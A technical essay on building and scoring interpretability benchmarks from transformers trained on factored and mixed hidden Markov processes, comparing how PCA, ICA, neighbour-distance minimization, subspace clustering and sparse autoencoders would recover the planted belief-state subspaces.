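If the dimension counts of the separate subspaces add up to the combined count, the subspaces share no direction. This is a weaker condition than being at right angles, although Shai and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. For example, two lines that cross at ten degrees share no direction and together span two dimensions, but they are far from perpendicular.

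The difference between 14 and 12 doesn't prove that the factors share directions either, because the 95% cutoff alone could produce it. Each Bloch Walk needed four directions, which leaves six for the three Mess3 factors. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the five subspaces are exactly perpendicular and have equal variance. Each Mess3 factor has 96% of its variance in two directions, and each Bloch Walk has 92% in two directions and 2% in each of two more. Counted separately, the factors need $2+2+2+4+4=14$ directions. In the pooled data, the ten main directions hold 94.4% of the variance, and any two of the weak ones bring the total past 95%, so the pooled count is 12.

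To test directly whether the factor subspaces are perpendicular, Shai and colleagues computed the overlap, defined in the previous section, between every pair. Training reduced it sharply for all ten pairs, but only in the first two directions of each factor. Those two directions were also enough to recover most of each factor's belief geometry. The network therefore holds five nearly perpendicular planes, along with some weaker directions that the factors may share. The five planes are the clear target for blind recovery, and a method should not be penalized for missing the weaker directions.

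### Dependent factors, noise and recurrent networks

The vary-one procedure does not work for the dependency chain, where the sub-tokens of one factor change the dynamics of the next. For such processes, Shai and colleagues propose using the directions that the regression assigns to each factor. Results for a transformer trained on the chain were much the same as before. Regression recovered all five geometries, and it took ten dimensions to explain 95% of the variance in the activations. A network can therefore keep the factored form even when the factors influence one another.

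The noise experiments tested what happens when the factored form loses information. At every noise level, the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps, then expanded as the network reduced its loss further. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the final spread of variance differed only slightly from the noise-free case. From 10% upwards, the network used more and more dimensions. Even with half the tokens replaced, the final curve of cumulative variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

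Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in tendency towards factored representations. A benchmark builder can also vary the noise, as in their sweep, to produce networks that depart from the factored form by different amounts. A network saved early in training on noisy data may look factored when the finished one does not, so the builder has to run the checks on the exact checkpoint that the blind method will receive.

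The same five-factor process gave a less clear result in recurrent networks. Shai and colleagues tested plain recurrent networks (RNNs) and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which have gates that control what they store:

| Network | Width | Directions needed for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 120 | 11 |
| RNN | 32 | about 10 |
| RNN | 64 | about 16 |
| RNN | 256 | no count given; curve closer to the factored than to the joint prediction |
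| LSTM | 32 | more than 10; similar to an RNN of about twice the width |

Linear regression found all five belief geometries in every network. The two smaller widths are too small to represent the joint beliefs, so only the RNN of width 256 tests whether a network learns the joint or the factored form, and its representation was closer to the factored one. But the wider RNNs and the LSTM spread their activations over more directions than the theory predicts. Transformers are therefore cleaner benchmarks, while a recurrent network could be a harder test for a method that already works on transformers.

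### The two-component mixture

Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on an equal mixture of two Mess3 processes. The predicted geometry is the pair of cones described earlier.

The linear map reached a held-out $R^2$ of about 0.985, against about 0.45 for an untrained network, so training removed about 97% of the error that remained with random weights. When Ray and colleagues kept only contexts that left little doubt about the source, the activations occupied fewer dimensions and the cone of the unlikely component shrank towards its tip, as the theory predicts.

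Regression recovered the beliefs from every layer except the first. During training, the regression error in these layers fell roughly as a power of the excess loss. The error in each layer levelled off after the loss had stopped improving, and it did so later in deeper layers, so a network can reach its final loss before its geometry has settled.

Ray and colleagues found the cleanest geometry with small initial weights, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02, well below their software's default. They suggest that small weights lead the network to build new features, whereas large ones let it fit the data by slightly changing its random starting features. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) proves a related result for a simplified transformer. With small initial weights, the change in the weight matrices starts with few independent directions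 and gains more in stages. A benchmark network trained with default settings may therefore predict well but have a messier geometry.

An untrained network is also a fairly easy baseline to beat. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used trained controls instead. A language model wrote text influenced by a hidden process with eight states, and a student network learned from this text. One control network was exposed to the eight states just as often but had not learned how each state constrains the next. Its $R^2$ came within about 0.08 of the student's. For the Mess3 mixture, a comparable control would be a network trained on only one of the two components. Its training would give it no need to track the posterior weights, so a high score on those weights would suggest a problem with the probe.

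### The low-rank-output objection

The transformer's output layer, rather than belief states, might explain the results of the product experiments. This layer gives each token a score, called a logit, by multiplying the final activation by a fixed vector for that token. The token probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) notes that essentially all modern language models work this way. If the best logits vary in only a few directions, the final activations don't need to vary in any more directions than that.

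For independent factors, they do vary in only a few directions. The probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its sub-tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per factor:

$$\log P(x)=\sum_{n=1}^{5}\log P_n(z_n).$$

Adding the same number to all logits does not change the predicted probabilities, so a factor with three sub-tokens needs two directions and a factor with four needs three. The total is again 12. A network that represented only what its output layer needs would therefore use about as many dimensions as Shai and colleagues measured, with a separate group of directions for each factor.

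Regression onto the beliefs would not expose such a network. For the Mess3 factors in this experiment, the probability that the next sub-token is $z$ is

$$P(z)=0.26+0.22\,\eta_z,$$

where $\eta_z$ is the belief in the state that favours $z$. The belief and the forecast determine each other through a straight-line formula. The network holds logarithms of probabilities at its output, but these probabilities vary only between about 0.28 and 0.44. Over that range, the logarithm departs from a straight line by at most about 6% of its total change. A linear map could therefore recover the Mess3 fractal almost perfectly from the logits alone.

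*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) also points out that no linear probe can distinguish Mess3's beliefs from its next-token probabilities. It tested pretrained language models on long sequences from 40 HMMs, measuring how much better a linear map recovered beliefs from the activations than from controls such as the next-token probabilities. The activations had no advantage for Mess3, as the theory requires. Across the 40 HMMs, their advantage was larger where the theory predicted it would be.

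The output layer also makes the network unlikely to use the joint form in its last layer. Token probabilities are a linear function of the joint belief, but logits are not, so a single matrix multiplication could not turn joint beliefs into the right logits. The factored form is much closer to what the output layer needs, so an earlier layer would be a fairer place to compare the two.

Theories of next-token training show that the output task can shape the geometry, but they do not predict five separate planes, so they support the objection only in a general way. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) and *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) both study simplified models in which the vector for each context can take any value. Training shapes these vectors according to which tokens can follow which contexts. In the five-factor process, every token can follow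 every context, so there is no such pattern to learn.

The noise sweep addresses part of the objection. The networks trained on noisy data eventually used many more dimensions, so neither the output layer nor the training method limits them to ten. These networks also collapsed to few dimensions early in training, which shows that a low-dimensional phase occurs even when the best final solution uses more dimensions.

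But the sweep does not show that the early phase reflects a preference for factors. Noise changes the best logits less than one might expect. Let $s$ be the logit of a token without noise, measured from the value for equally likely tokens. If the current belief is a product, the logit with noise level $\varepsilon$ is almost exactly

$$\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\,e^{s}+\varepsilon\big).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the values $s=0.5$ and $s=-0.5$ become 0.418 and −0.378, close to the 0.4 and −0.4 that multiplying by 0.8 would give. The best logits are therefore still close to a sum of one term per factor, although correlated beliefs add further departures from that sum. A network that learns the largest patterns first would find the sum early and the corrections later. The gradual growth in rank described above would produce the same sequence, even if the network had no preference for factors.

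Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. The first is to train on a process with 243 hidden states and 432 tokens that has no product form. If its activations also pass through a phase of about ten dimensions, that phase is not specific to factored processes. The second is to use factors whose beliefs contain more information than their next-token forecasts. For example, five typical three-state HMMs with two sub-tokens each would have a joint vocabulary of only 32 tokens, and would need five dimensions for the logits, ten for the factored beliefs and 242 for the joint beliefs.

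### Why the mixture is stronger evidence

In Ray and colleagues' mixture, beliefs have five dimensions, but a forecast over three possible tokens has only two. The output layer alone therefore cannot account for the full geometry.

The posterior weight gives the sharpest test because a linear map from the exact next-token forecasts to the weight would have an $R^2$ of 0. Both Mess3 components treat the three tokens alike, so cyclically relabelling the tokens in any context gives an equally likely context with the same weight and a correspondingly relabelled forecast. The weight therefore has the same covariance with the probability of each token. Since the three probabilities always sum to 1, these covariances sum to zero, so each is zero.

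The trained network's $R^2$ of about 0.985 leaves 1.5% of the variance in the beliefs unexplained. Unless changes in the weight account for less than that, the network must hold information about the weight that is absent from its forecast. The two cones confirm this visually, since they grow and shrink with the weight. A separate $R^2$ for the weight would still be useful, because the overall score can be high even if one part fits poorly.

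This result doesn't prove that the network stores the beliefs to predict later tokens. To forecast even the next token, it has to average the two components' forecasts according to their weights, so it may compute the weights and both sets of beliefs as intermediate steps. This information can remain in the residual stream after the network has used it, because each layer adds to the stream. For a benchmark, the reason matters less than the fact that the five-dimensional geometry is in the activations and is more than a copy of the output.

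### Whether the network uses the geometry

A linear map can also find beliefs in directions that have little effect on the network's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that the original Mess3 experiment did not test its directions causally. It argues that probes fitted without a penalty on large coefficients (regularization) favour directions that give the wrong result when researchers change the activations along them.

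Mess3 suits such a test because the correct output for every belief is known. With $\alpha=0.85$ and $x=0.05$, a uniform belief gives each token a probability of one third. Moving the activation to the point for the belief $(0.85,0.075,0.075)$ should change the three probabilities to about 0.674, 0.163 and 0.163. If the output barely changes, the probe has found a representation of the belief that the rest of the network does not use.

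With a product process, the experimenter can run a more demanding version of this test by replacing the part of an activation in one factor's plane with the corresponding part from another context. The network's forecast for that factor's sub-token should then match its forecast in the other context, while its forecasts for the other four sub-tokens should stay the same. This swap would directly test whether the network uses these planes throughout its layers, as Shai and colleagues suggest based on the factored embedding.

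### A checklist for accepting a network

A trained network is ready to serve as a benchmark if it passes these checks:

1. **Loss.** The excess loss is smaller than the cost of missing the least important factor or component.
2. **Beliefs.** Regression recovers each factor or component separately on held-out contexts, along with the posterior weights in a mixture. It clearly beats shuffled beliefs and an untrained network. To support a claim about more than the output, it also beats the exact next-token forecasts.
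3. **Dimensions.** The activations occupy about the predicted number of dimensions, in a network wide enough to hold the alternative.
4. **Arrangement.** The overlap between subspaces matches the planted design. For a product, this means nearly perpendicular planes. For a crowded mixture, the builder records the actual overlaps.
5. **Use.** Changing the activation within one subspace changes the forecast by the calculated amount.
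6. **Stability.** The result holds for several random starting points, at the layer and checkpoint that the blind method will receive.

The network may still be usable if only one factor or component fails, provided the builder removes it from the answer key before scoring.

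## Scoring a recovered decomposition

A blind method returns a list of subspaces, and a researcher must decide how many of them are right. The researcher should set the scoring rules before running the method, because most outputs can look partly successful under some measure.

### What a method can be asked to recover

A blind method can recover the number of parts and the directions that belong to each. The answer does not include the order of the parts, because activations come without factor labels, or the coordinates within a subspace, because a belief geometry is fixed only up to a linear transformation.

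This rules out scores that compare coordinates one at a time. A common one is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true coordinate with one recovered coordinate and averages the absolute correlations. If a method returns the correct plane for a Mess3 factor but with its axes rotated by 45 degrees, each correlation is only 0.71. The $R^2$ of a linear regression from the whole plane to the true coordinates stays the same under any rotation.

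### The matrix of R² values

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023) scores networks that divide a scene into "slots", ideally one per object. Its procedure carries over to belief geometries with few changes:

1. Divide the sequences into three sets, keeping each sequence whole, since neighbouring positions share most of their context.
2. Project the activations onto each recovered subspace.
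3. On the first set, fit a linear regression from each projection to the true beliefs of each part.
4. On the second set, compute the $R^2$ of every regression. Enter the value for subspace $i$ and part $j$ as $R_{ij}$ in a matrix.
5. Match subspaces to parts one-to-one so that the total $R^2$ is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment efficiently.
6. Keep the matching and recompute the matrix on the third set.

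If the contexts are a full enumeration rather than a random sample, each should be weighted by its probability, as *Pretty Linear Liars* does for its Mess3 sequences. *Slot Contrastive Networks* (2020) points out that $R^2$ is negative when a regression predicts worse than the average would. These negative values can be set to zero before matching.

With $K$ planted parts, and $\pi(j)$ as the subspace matched to part $j$, the matched mean is

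$$\bar R=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}R_{\pi(j),j}.$$

An unmatched part counts as zero, which matters when a method returns too few subspaces. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested common scores on artificial representations. A representation that kept only one of ten factors got a perfect MCC of 1.0, because MCC averaged only over matched pairs. If a method returns too many subspaces, the extra ones stay unmatched, as in the matching rule of *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026).

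A method could get a matched mean as high as a supervised probe's by returning the entire activation space once for every part. The remaining entries of the matrix, called leakage, reveal this, as do the dimensions of the subspaces. Adding a row for the full activations also helps, because it gives the highest $R^2$ that a linear readout achieves for each part. A low score in that row means that the problem lies in the network rather than the method.

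Four kinds of error can then be read from the results:

| Error | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Missed part | Even all recovered subspaces together predict it poorly |
| Split part | No single subspace predicts it well, but several together do |
| Merged parts | One subspace predicts two or more parts well |
| Spurious subspace | It predicts no part better than the controls do |

Detecting that a method has split one part requires an extra regression that uses several subspaces together. If a method returns the two perpendicular directions of a Mess3 triangle as separate parts, each has an $R^2$ of 0.5, and the two together reach 1. The one-to-one matching can also pair a missed part with a spurious subspace because both are left over. A matched pair therefore counts as a recovery only above a threshold chosen in advance.

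### A merge behind a good average

The following numbers are invented. A process has three planted parts, A, B and C, each occupying a plane, and a method has returned three subspaces:

| | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace 1 (four dimensions) | **0.95** | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Subspace 2 (two dimensions) | 0.04 | **0.72** | 0.02 |
| Subspace 3 (two dimensions) | 0.02 | 0.03 | **0.94** |

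The best assignment is the diagonal, with a matched mean of 0.87. But subspace 1 predicts A and B almost equally well, so the method has merged these two parts, and subspace 2 is a poorer copy of B. Reporting only the matched mean would wrongly suggest that the method had separated all three parts.

Averaging the leakage also hides the problem, because the mean of the six off-diagonal entries is only 0.18. The largest off-diagonal entry in each row is more useful. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* subtracts it from the row's matched entry and averages the differences. Here the differences are 0.04, 0.68 and 0.91, which average 0.54, far below the matched mean.

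 The dimensions give the same warning, since the method has used eight where the planted parts need six.

### Principal angles

A regression can succeed from a subspace that contains a part along with much else, so a direct comparison of the subspaces is a useful second measure. In the notation of the earlier overlap formula, the singular values of $Q_A^{\top}Q_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles $\theta_i$ between $A$ and $B$. The smallest of these is the least angle between any direction in $A$ and any direction in $B$, and each later one is the least angle among directions perpendicular to those already used. Shai and colleagues define the overlap for subspaces of any two dimensions $k_A$ and $k_B$ as

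$$\mathrm{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{1}{\min(k_A,k_B)}\sum_{i=1}^{\min(k_A,k_B)}\cos^2\theta_i .$$

For subspaces of equal dimension, this is the overlap used earlier, and its chance level is again $k/d$. The builder obtains a reference subspace for each part from vary-one analysis or from the regression coefficients. A recovered subspace should have an overlap near 1 with the reference subspace of its own part. Shai and colleagues also compare their overlaps with those in many randomly initialized networks, which are a more realistic baseline than random planes.

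The individual angles are also worth reporting, because different errors can give the same overlap. Two planes have an overlap of 0.5 if they share one line and are otherwise perpendicular, which suggests a split, or if both angles are 45 degrees, which suggests that the method has mixed two parts. The dimensions are worth reporting because a small subspace inside a larger one has an overlap of 1 with it.

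### When zero leakage is the wrong target

If the true beliefs of two parts are correlated, a perfectly recovered subspace for one will partly predict the other. For dependent slots, *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* therefore drops the subtraction and reports only the matched score. This avoids penalizing a correct recovery for the correlation, but the score can then no longer detect a subspace that merges two parts.

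A better approach is to calculate the expected leakage from the answer key. Let $G_{mj}$ be the $R^2$ of a regression from the true beliefs of part $m$ to those of part $j$, on the same contexts. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* computes a matrix of this kind to learn how well a probe for one HMM should work on another. For a subspace $i$ matched to part $m$, the share of the remaining variance that it explains is

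$$\frac{R_{ij}-G_{mj}}{1-G_{mj}}.$$

This is close to zero for a clean recovery and close to one for a full merge.

The expected leakage can be zero even when the beliefs about different factors are statistically dependent, as in the five-factor chain of Shai and colleagues, where every off-diagonal entry of $G$ is zero. Given the outputs of the earlier factors, the average belief about a later factor equals the distribution of its state, which stays at its starting value because all variants share one stationary distribution. The earlier outputs change how far the belief moves from the centre, but not its average direction. The beliefs in the two-factor chain described earlier, with $p=q$ throughout, are also dependent but not linearly correlated. A chain whose variants have different stationary distributions can produce true linear leakage.

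In a two-component mixture, leakage is unavoidable. The entries of a cone's vector $w_c\eta_c$ add up to $w_c$, and the other weight is $1-w_c$, so either cone predicts the other's size perfectly. Their shapes are also correlated. For the two Mess3 components with $\alpha=0.60$ and $\alpha=0.79$, component 1's true cone predicts component 2's with an $R^2$ of about 0.95 after two tokens, so a clean recovery can barely be distinguished from a merge in such short contexts. As the source becomes clear, the shapes stop predicting each other, but the sizes still do, and with equal priors the $R^2$ cannot fall below 0.2.

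### Controls for a blind test

The whole procedure, including any training the discovery method needs, should also run on an untrained network as a baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that SAEs often had similar reconstruction and interpretability scores on trained and random networks. Supervised measures separate the two better, but random networks still score far above zero. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes on the residual stream reached 94% accuracy in a trained language model and 84% in a random one.

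A random grouping is a baseline that tests whether the method's grouping improves prediction. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* divides SAE latents at random into sets of the same sizes as the real clusters. The sizes have to match because a larger set spans more directions and so predicts more. For a method that returns subspaces directly, the baseline is random subspaces of the same dimensions. If the activations spread evenly over ten dimensions, with five factors in perpendicular planes, a random plane predicts each factor with an average $R^2$ of 0.2.

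The random groups must go through the same matching as the real ones, because choosing the best assignment raises the score even when the groups are meaningless. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when there were only twice as many samples as recovered dimensions. Held-out $R^2$ stayed near zero in their tests. For methods built on SAEs, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a control that freezes random dictionary directions while the rest of the SAE trains. If a learned dictionary does no better than this control, learning the directions has contributed little.

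Choosing the settings is a less obvious problem. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs at 13 sparsity levels on each of three layers, clustered their latents, and tabulated recovery for the best setting (a later section gives the scores). Each run was unsupervised, but picking the run with the highest $R^2$ uses the true beliefs. Runs can't be picked this way in a language model, where no true beliefs are available.

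Selecting the best-scoring setting also inflates the score. If 39 settings are equally good and their scores vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score will exceed that average by about 0.11 by chance. Scoring on held-out contexts does not remove all of this bias, because a setting may suit one network or one planted answer. Choosing the number of clusters by $R^2$ is worse, because it reveals roughly how many parts there are.

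Settings should come from a rule that uses only activations, such as reconstruction error or agreement between repeated runs. Alternatively, one can tune a method on one process using the known decomposition, then test it on others without changing any settings. In either case, the results for all settings tried should appear alongside those for the chosen one. The best score can then serve as an upper limit on what the method could achieve with perfect tuning.

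### An ordered series of test processes

The proposed series of tests below follows an order suggested by the constructions in the earlier sections. It is not an established standard.

| Step | Process | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distinct factors | Several parts to separate, with differences in variance and shape to help |
| 2 | Identical factors | No differences in variance or shape |
| 3 | Chained factors | Statistical dependence between parts |
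| 4 | Noisy factors | Activations that depart from the factored form by a controlled amount |
| 5 | Two components | Cones whose sizes are tied together, with correlated shapes |
| 6 | Many components, within the network's width | A large unknown number of parts, most of them nearly inactive late in a sequence |
| 7 | Mixtures of products | Parts at two levels: factors within components |
| 8 | More parts than dimensions | Subspaces that cannot all be perpendicular |

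*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* uses a process suitable for step 1, with three Mess3 factors and two Bloch Walks, all with different parameters. The independent process of Shai and colleagues is closer to step 2 because it uses the same parameters for all factors of a type. In that case, a method that relies on variance may rotate two equal factors into each other by any angle $\theta$. Each recovered subspace then predicts one factor with an $R^2$ of $\cos^2\theta$ and the other with an $R^2$ of $\sin^2\theta$. At 45 degrees all four entries are 0.5, so a block of equal, intermediate values indicates this failure.

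Step 3 needs two versions, one with factors that are dependent but linearly uncorrelated and one with linearly correlated factors, because a method may handle only one of them. In step 4, a drop in the score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the row for the full activations, which shows how much of each factor's belief is still linearly readable.

Step 7 needs a separate score for each level. A method that returns one subspace per component has merged the factors but correctly separated the sources, and a single matrix of factors would show only the merge. In step 8, the supervised $R^2$ may be well below 1, so each part's blind score should be compared with that value rather than with 1. The planted subspaces overlap, so a correct recovery has to reproduce their measured overlaps instead of reducing them to zero.

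The steps from 5 onwards differ from the earlier ones in more than difficulty. A method designed for parts that are rarely active could fail on products, where every factor matters at every position, and still succeed on a large mixture. Running the whole series is therefore more informative than stopping at the first failure.

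## What each unsupervised method assumes, and which process breaks it

An unsupervised method has no labels, so it must separate the parts of an activation by some statistical property, such as differences in variance or independence. It can succeed only on processes whose parts have that property. Researchers have tested few of these methods on belief geometries, so in most cases this section relies on theory and calculations with the true beliefs instead of experiments.

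### PCA and equal variances

In a product process, the leading principal directions together span all the factors' subspaces. PCA can separate these directions by factor only if the factors differ in variance.

The smallest example of the problem has two independent factors that each contribute one number, $u$ and $v$, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The points $(u,v)$ fill a square. Each number has variance $\tfrac13$, and the variance along a direction at angle $\theta$ is

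$$\tfrac13\cos^2\theta+\tfrac13\sin^2\theta=\tfrac13.$$

The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA does not favor the sides of the square over its diagonals. The axes it returns depend on chance variation in the sample.

Nearly equal variances cause almost as much trouble. In a sample of 10,000 contexts, two independent coordinates typically have a chance correlation of about 0.01. If their variances differ by 1%, this correlation turns the principal directions by about 32 degrees.

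If a network stored the beliefs of the independent five-factor process at their true scale, identical factors would have equal variances, and PCA could at best separate the six Mess3 directions from the four Bloch Walk directions. But training may make those variances unequal. In the trained token embedding of Shai and colleagues, successive principal components separated different factors, which suggests that identical factors had different variances there. They did not score this as a blind recovery, and another training run might leave the variances closer together.

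In a mixture, PCA blends the components even when their variances differ. The two Mess3 components described earlier are symmetric in the three tokens, which determines the form of the principal directions of the true beliefs. One direction is the difference between the two posterior weights, which belongs equally to both cones. The other four form two pairs, each combining matching directions from both triangles. After two tokens, about 77% of the leading pair's squared length comes from component 2 and 23% from component 1.

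### Independent components and independent subspaces

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the coordinates are statistically independent, a stricter condition than being uncorrelated. It first rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction, which removes the differences in variance that PCA relies on. It then finds the rotation that makes the coordinates' distributions as far from Gaussian (bell-shaped) as possible. This works because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so a direction that mixes factors usually looks more Gaussian than one that does not.

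A common measure of distance from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis. For a coordinate $s$ with average zero, it is

$$\kappa=\frac{E[s^4]}{E[s^2]^2}-3,$$

where $E$ stands for the average. A Gaussian has $\kappa=0$, and flat distributions have negative values. In the square, the value along a direction at angle $\theta$ is

$$\kappa(\theta)=-1.2\,(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta),$$

which is −1.2 along the sides and −0.6 along the diagonals. The sides are the least Gaussian directions, so ICA finds the two factors that PCA could not separate.

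Belief geometries are harder because a factor with three hidden states occupies a plane. After one token, a Mess3 belief sits at one of the three corners of a small triangle. Its excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction within the plane and −0.75 in a direction halfway between two such planes. ICA can therefore find directions that lie inside the planes, but its choice of axes within each plane is arbitrary. It also returns the ten directions of the five-factor process without showing which pairs share a plane.

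Independent subspace analysis (ISA) requires independence only between groups of coordinates. One version runs ICA and then groups directions whose squared coordinates are correlated. For a Mess3 factor after one token, the correlation between the two squared coordinates in its plane is exactly −1, because all three corners are equally far from the centre. The correlation is zero between independent factors, so it is easy to identify which directions pair up.

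The parts ISA finds depend on which contexts are used. After one token, a Bloch Walk's four beliefs are the corners of a square, which is a product of two coin flips, so ISA could correctly split them into two one-dimensional parts. After two tokens, no rotation makes the coordinates independent, and the plane becomes a single part. Pooling different positions in the sequence can also link otherwise independent factors. All beliefs start at the centre and spread out over time, so position acts as a hidden common cause. For example, the variance of a Mess3 factor's beliefs grows by about 22% from the first token to the second. Using activations from one position at a time avoids this problem.

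Chained factors and a noisy channel both break the independence assumption. In the chain of Shai and colleagues, the variance of the second factor's belief after one token is 2.9 times as large when the first factor emitted a 1 as when it emitted a 0 or a 2. A search based on kurtosis is therefore not guaranteed to stop at the true planes, even though they are uncorrelated.

Mixtures violate independence more severely because their component weights sum to one. No published work appears to test ICA or ISA on belief geometries, even for independent factors, where the case for them is strongest.

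### Minimizing distances to neighbours

A newer method with a similar aim comes from *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, whose toy experiment with two groups of features appeared in the section on superposition. Neighbour-distance minimization (NDM) learns a rotation $R$ of the activation space and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. Let $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ be the part of activation $n$ that falls in block $s$, and let $n^*$ be its nearest neighbour within that block. The rotation minimizes

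$$\frac1N\sum_{s}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)},\hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big).$$

If a block contains exactly one part, its points lie on that part's shape and have close neighbours, but if it mixes pieces of several parts, the points spread over all their combinations and neighbours are farther apart.

Neighbour distance is a rough stand-in for entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads. A rotation does not change the entropy of the whole cloud, so lowering the entropies of the blocks lowers their total correlation:

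$$C=\sum_s H\big(\hat h^{(s)}\big)-H\big(\hat h\big).$$

For the square, the two entropies add up to 1.386 nats along the sides and 1.693 nats along the diagonals. The total correlation is zero along the sides and 0.307 nats along the diagonals, so this criterion also picks out the factors.

The method does not need the size of each part in advance. It starts with small blocks of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between them during training. Whenever the mutual information between two blocks exceeds a threshold, the method merges them and training continues. This could group the two directions of a Mess3 plane without prior knowledge that the plane exists.

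In the toy model, the learned rotation separated the two planted groups of features almost perfectly, and experiments with other numbers and sizes of groups also came close to the true grouping. The second test used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model in which researchers had already traced some of the intermediate quantities. This test replaced the activation in one block at a time with its value from another input and measured whether the effect was concentrated in a single block. On a scale where 0 means an even spread and higher values mean more concentration, the learned blocks averaged 0.71, compared with 0.38 for the better of two PCA baselines and 0.21 for a random rotation.

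The five-factor process fits the method's assumptions well because its factors are independent and lie in perpendicular planes. The method would merge chained factors only if their mutual information exceeded the merging threshold. It would merge the components of a two-component mixture, since one weight determines the other and the method is designed to place mutually exclusive features in the same block, as alternative values of one variable. For two Mess3 components, a single five-dimensional block would be a fair description of the independence structure but would miss the planted decomposition. Because the blocks are always perpendicular, the method cannot return overlapping subspaces. No published experiment appears to have applied it to belief geometries.

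### Neighbour graphs

Isomap and UMAP are common tools for visualising high-dimensional data. Both start by linking each point to its nearest neighbours. Isomap measures the distance between two points as the shortest path through these links, then arranges the points in fewer dimensions to match those distances. UMAP arranges them so that linked points stay close together.

NDM looks for neighbours within small blocks, whereas Isomap and UMAP look for them in the whole space, where the five-factor process forms a ten-dimensional cloud. If we divide each dimension into ten bins, the cloud has $10^{10}$ cells, and a million contexts leave at least 99.99% of them empty. Five separate planes have only $5\times10^2=500$ cells, with an average of 10,000 contexts in each. In an evenly filled ten-dimensional cube, a point's nearest neighbour among a million is still about a quarter of a side away,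 so "neighbours" would differ noticeably in several factors at once.

More data would not solve the problem. On a flat shape without holes or dents, the shortest path between two points is a straight line, so Isomap's distances become ordinary distances and its output matches PCA's. The belief regions of independent factors together form such a shape, so even with unlimited data that filled it, Isomap would fail to separate factors with equal variance, as PCA does. UMAP's layout is not a linear function of the activations, so it does not provide a subspace to score either.

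These methods are better suited to mixtures late in the context. If a network stores two Mess3 components as cones at the scale of the true beliefs, the full-size triangles have sides of length 1.41 and are at least 0.82 apart. Once the source is clear from most contexts, a neighbour graph can split into one piece per component, though the remaining ambiguous contexts lie between the triangles and may join the pieces. Neighbour graphs could also help with a large bag of coins, where the beliefs form a curved family with only two parameters. Neither application has a published test on belief geometries.

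### Clustering points into subspaces

Subspace clustering is designed for data in which every point lies in one of several subspaces. A standard version has three steps:

1. Write each point as a weighted sum of as few other points as possible.
2. Link each point to those it used. Points usually need the fewest helpers when the helpers come from their own subspace.
3. Cut the resulting network into groups, and fit a subspace to each.

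Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the underlying assumption as

$$x_i=U_{\ell(i)}\,z_i+\text{noise},$$

where $\ell(i)$ is the single subspace to which point $i$ belongs, the matrix $U_{\ell(i)}$ spans it, and $z_i$ gives the position within it. They note that methods based on neighbour graphs make the same assumption.

A product process violates the assumption that each activation belongs to a single group $\ell(i)$, because the activation at every position is a sum of contributions from all five factors. Reproducing a point generally takes about ten others, drawn from the whole cloud. The method would therefore either return one ten-dimensional group or split the points arbitrarily.

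In a mixture, the assumption becomes approximately true as the context makes clear which component generated the sequence. Late in the context, an activation from a Mess3 component lies almost entirely in that component's three-dimensional subspace, so three other points from the same component are enough to express it. The subspaces do not have to be perpendicular, so the method is also reasonable when the network has too few dimensions to give every component its own perpendicular subspace, provided the subspaces are different enough.

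Selecting the right contexts is difficult without the ground truth. Ray and colleagues filtered activations by the true uncertainty about the source, which is not available to an unsupervised method. Such a method could filter by position instead, but they report that the collapse onto one component is then noisier. For the slowly separating Mess3 pair described earlier, only the end of a 127-token sequence would be suitable.

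*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* applies a form of subspace clustering to the directions in an SAE's dictionary rather than to the activations. Clustering the activations of a mixture directly appears to be untested.

### What sparse autoencoders assume

SAEs allow an activation to contain several features at once, which solves the main problem of subspace clustering on products. But they also assume that each feature is a single, sparsely active direction, and a belief triangle fits that assumption poorly. Shai and colleagues suggest that belief geometries may explain why some SAE latents are active on a large share of inputs.

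Two latents can represent a belief triangle exactly. The SAE's constant offset sits at one corner, the latents' directions run along the two edges that meet there, and their activations are the probabilities of the other two states. For five factors, this solution has ten latents that are active on nearly every input, so training for sparsity discourages it.

The usual sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents, can be lower for the wrong directions. In the square example, consider a dictionary with two perpendicular axes, each with one direction for positive values and one for negative values. Any such pair of axes reconstructs the points perfectly, so only the penalty distinguishes them. The average penalty is 1 if the axes follow the sides and 0.943 if they follow the diagonals. It is therefore lowest for directions that point at the corners of the square, where both factors take extreme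 values. Sparse coding suits features that are usually near zero, but a belief is often far from its average.

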